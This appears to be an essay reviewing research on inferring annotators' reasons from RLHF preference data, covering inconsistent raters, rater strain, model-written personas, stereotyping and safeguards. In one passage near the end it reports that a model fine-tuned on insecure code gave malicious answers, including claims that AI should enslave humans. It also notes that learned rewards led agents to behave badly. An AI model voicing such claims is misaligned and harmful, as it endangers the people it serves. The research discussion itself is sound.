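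Analysts can misunderstand annotators who pass every test but interpret the instructions differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, an analyst may infer that they hold opposing values. Interviews about how annotators understand the criteria could reveal these different interpretations.

The paper's best-known result is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm judgement on 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by about 13 points. But the 13 points are the gap between the mean ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would shift the overall mean by 6 or 7 points.

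The flips come from simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels of only consistent annotators had a different majority on 17 of the dataset's 150 prompts, and panels of only inconsistent annotators had a different majority on 11. The 18.6% seems to combine the two, since 28 of 150 is about that share. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators flips the majority on about 11% of prompts.

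The measure of inconsistency is open to question. For each annotator and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, the researchers divided the variance of the person's ratings on that theme by the variance of an equal number of ratings drawn at random from all of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 suggests that the theme made no difference to the ratings. But someone who distinguishes sharply between a question about privacy law and a request to track an ex-partner will also have a high variance within the privacy theme.

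The less consistent half of annotators judged prompts to be less harmful. Discarding their answers therefore removes a more permissive view that some of them may hold. Treating all of them as having no view would be a different kind of false attribution. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

### The annotator's state

An annotator's passing state can look like a value if it affects many choices in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that developers audit for this in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They hypothesize that annotators under sustained strain, for example from hours of reading about abuse or suicide, come to prefer responses that offer immediate reassurance. If strained annotators make a share f of the choices, and strain raises their chance of choosing the reassuring response by δ, that response's overall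 share rises by f × δ.

With f = 20% and δ = 15 points, a pair that would have split 50/50 instead splits 53/47, and an ideal reward model learns a score gap of 0.12. Collecting more choices under the same conditions doesn't remove the gap. Training the chatbot can then magnify the gap, multiplying the odds of the reassuring response by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

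All these numbers are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested whether the effect exists. Their evidence that annotators are under strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from comparisons of chatbot responses. They plan a pilot study to check whether they can measure reassuring language reliably in the output of three versions of one open model, but it would not show that strained annotators caused any of that language. A direct test needs records of what each annotator had read and for how long, which developers rarely publish.

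The proposal concerns distress more than tiredness. The nearest evidence on tiredness is that radiologists may make more errors at the end of a shift. A developer with timestamps could look for both by putting comparisons in random order and checking whether annotators' choices drift during a session. Without a random order, choices might drift only because later comparisons covered different topics.

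### A plausible story for either choice

Language models can explain a choice convincingly whether or not anyone made it. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models a prompt and two responses and asked for a one-sentence persona of a user who would prefer a specified response. They did this for both the chosen and the rejected response in 300 comparisons from each of four datasets. A persona counted as accurate if GPT-4o, after reading it, picked the response that the persona was meant to explain.

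The personas from Llama 3.1 405B were accurate 91% of the time, and accuracy was only about six points lower for rejected responses than for chosen ones. Three doctoral students judged a sample of both kinds of persona similarly plausible, though they expected the personas for rejected responses to describe fewer people.

Balepur and colleagues use the personas to train chatbots that can serve different needs, so a persona only needs to be one that could describe somebody. They acknowledge that there is no ground truth, because many personas fit any one choice. Someone who asks what to eat tonight and prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak" may be a vegetarian, like the enthusiasm, or want a short answer. The 91% therefore means that the persona points to the intended response, not that the annotator resembled the persona.

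The result suggests an easy check on any method that explains choices in words. The model explains both the recorded choice and its opposite, and a judge who hasn't seen the record tries to identify which explanation goes with the real choice. If the judge can't, the explanation contains no evidence about the annotator beyond the choice itself. Success is less conclusive, because the judge may know which response most people prefer.

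SynthesizeMe uses a different check. It starts with explanations that Ryan and colleagues call "purely speculation" and keeps those that lead to correct predictions. With few comparisons, though, a false explanation can pass by luck. The Chatbot Arena users in their tests had a median of seven comparisons. If the system holds back three of the seven for checking, an uninformative set of explanations will predict all three correctly one time in eight. With ten such sets, the chance that at least one does so is 74%, assuming the sets' guesses are independent.

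### How stereotypes enter through personas

A persona attributes a trait to the person who made a choice. Balepur and colleagues required the form "The user is [attribute] and prefers [explanation of preference]", so the model had to name an attribute even if it had seen only one choice. For a learner who would prefer a fanciful memory aid for the word "zephyr", the persona was "a romantic thinker". As a precaution, the researchers asked for interests, information needs and personality traits and avoided protected attributes such as race.

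Even with these precautions, the inference still uses general associations to fill in what the choice leaves open. A chatbot later given the persona makes further inferences from it and may, for example, answer the "romantic thinker's" question about a tax return in poetic language.

Demographic details let a language model make more of these associations. Suppose the records showed that Ruth rents her flat and Omar owns his. Their choices on rent control are identical, so the model could distinguish between them only by these details. It would probably say that Ruth chose the short answer because she supports rent control and that Omar chose it because it was concise. Both explanations are wrong, but they would look better informed than explanations that ignored these details.

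Demographics may also help little with prediction. On PRISM, adding demographic details lowered the accuracy of Ryan and colleagues' largest LLM judge by half a point, but raised the smallest model's by about three points. Adding examples of users' past choices raised the largest judge's accuracy. Even a real gain from demographics would show only that the details are informative on average across users.

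### A group's reason assigned to its members

Suppose three annotators have the following preferences.

| | Short answers | Informal tone | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes |
| Share of the group | 67% | 67% | 67% |

A summary of the group as liking short, informal answers with lists would be correct about the majority on every point, but it would not accurately describe Ana, Ben or Chloe. More detailed profiles make the problem worse. If a profile lists ten independent preferences and 80% of the group share each one, only about 11% hold all ten.

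Paragraphs in Community Alignment are a real example, since most annotators dislike them but almost a fifth seem to prefer them. Movva and colleagues found that annotators' weights on sustainability also vary, with a mean of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.22. If these weights are normally distributed, about 10% of annotators favour responses that emphasise sustainability.

Differences between groups can mislead in the same way. Suppose 40% of left-leaning annotators and 30% of right-leaning ones choose the response about sustainability. With enough data the difference is statistically significant, and a language model might describe left-leaning users as people who want to hear about the environment, which would be wrong for the 60% who choose the other response.

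### What false reasons do in use

A personalised chatbot that acts on a reason the user doesn't hold can prevent the user from correcting it. If it wrongly infers that Omar prefers short answers, it will send him only short ones, and he will never get to choose a long one that supports rent control. Because his later choices will all be between short answers, they can't provide evidence against the inference.

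Some evidence suggests that personas help when they are true. Balepur and colleagues had eight students write 144 personas describing needs that a chatbot should meet. The students judged that a model trained on inferred personas tailored its answers to these needs better than an ordinary model did, clearly on one dataset and slightly on the other. The study didn't test false personas, but the researchers found that their model follows whatever persona it receives, and that an irrelevant or malicious one can lead to inaccurate or biased answers.

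Relabelling carries a similar risk. Reversing Arena votes against refusals made a reward model safer, even though no one knew why the voters disliked refusals. But if a developer decided that Community Alignment annotators undervalued the environment and reversed those choices too, this would teach a chatbot to bring up carbon footprints when beginners ask for help with their first website.

Claims about what a public wants depend on inferring annotators' reasons correctly. Balepur and colleagues also use personas to summarise datasets. In BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers on potentially harmful topics, the personas for chosen responses tended to include the word "meticulous", while those for rejected responses included "to-the-point". The researchers conclude that the annotators may have preferred longer answers. Someone who read only the personas might conclude that the public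 is meticulous, mistaking a difference between the responses for a trait of the people who judged them. In PluriHarms, a headline about how harmful people find certain requests would depend on whether the analyst included the less consistent half of the annotators.

Balepur and colleagues argue that inferred personas allow personalisation without collecting sensitive data, which is reasonable for their own personas because these describe imaginary users. SynthesizeMe attaches a persona to a particular person, so the inference itself can be sensitive. Listing "supports rent control" in Omar's profile would reveal a political opinion he never told the chatbot. The same entry would be false for Ruth, who could not dispute it unless somebody showed it to her.

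### Whether prediction is enough

Developers can reply that a reward model only has to predict which responses people prefer, so it doesn't matter whether it has learned their reasons. This is largely right for prompts like those in the training data. The earlier example shows that a false reason may make predictions only slightly worse on such prompts. The table covers pairs where only one response discusses sustainability, and compares a model that always penalises the topic with one that takes its relevance into account.

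| | Prompts like the training data | Questions about the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Always penalises sustainability | 67% | 27% |
| Knows when it is relevant | 73% | 73% |

Since only 13% of the pairs in the dataset involve sustainability, the six-point difference on familiar prompts lowers overall accuracy by less than one point. A developer could easily overlook a drop this small in an ordinary held-out test. On questions about the environment, the model that learned the false lesson does much worse than guessing.

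Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same point about strained annotators. If the same people supply both the training and test choices, a reward model that has learned the effects of their strain will appear accurate. Choices from new annotators working under better conditions would be a fairer test.

A model can also generalise from its training much further than a developer expects. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite experiments in which a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code gave malicious responses in conversations unrelated to programming, including claims that AI should enslave humans. Those experiments did not use preference comparisons, but they show that a model can fit its training examples and still generalise from them in a way that no sensible person would.

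Familiar prompts offer only limited protection, because training changes the responses. As the chatbot shifts towards whatever the reward model scores highly, it produces answers unlike any that the annotators compared. The earlier experiments on causal confusion showed the same pattern. Their learned rewards predicted new preferences well but led agents to behave badly.

The reply also applies only to prediction. A developer who tells a regulator that users value concision, or stores that sentence in someone's profile, is making a claim about people, and predicting held-out choices accurately can't show that the claim is true.

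### Safeguards

A method that infers reasons should be able to return none. Repeated comparisons help show when it should abstain. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. For a job of 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Someone who picks between two responses at random will match their earlier choice on 15 or more of 20 repeats only about 2% of the time, so 15 matches out of 20 would be a usable threshold for writing an individual profile.

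Many annotators don't make enough comparisons to include 15 to 20 repeats. For the median person in Community Alignment, that would be roughly a quarter of their comparisons. With fewer repeats, a developer can still estimate how stable choices are across the group, but has little basis for saying which individuals have settled preferences.

When several reasons fit, the method should report them together. After Ruth and Omar's first comparison, an accurate entry for either would read "chose the answer that was shorter and more favourable to rent control; cause unknown". The entry could also include a comparison that would separate the two explanations, between a short critical answer and a long favourable one. The alternatives need to differ in substance, because three rewordings of "likes concise answers" would only make one guess look better supported than it is. For sustainability, the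 missing comparisons are those on questions where sustainability matters, and Movva and colleagues advise developers to sample responses that guard against such associations.

People should also be able to contest what a system has inferred about them. Wojtowicz and colleagues built a system that lets people remove or change an inference, though a person approving an inference is weak evidence that it is true. A removal isn't final, because the system balances feedback against choices. If Omar removed "favours rent control", his choices could still raise its weight again.

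This is acceptable for a taste in films, but a removal should be binding when it concerns politics or health. A developer can guarantee that by personalising only harmless features such as formatting, as Movva and colleagues did.
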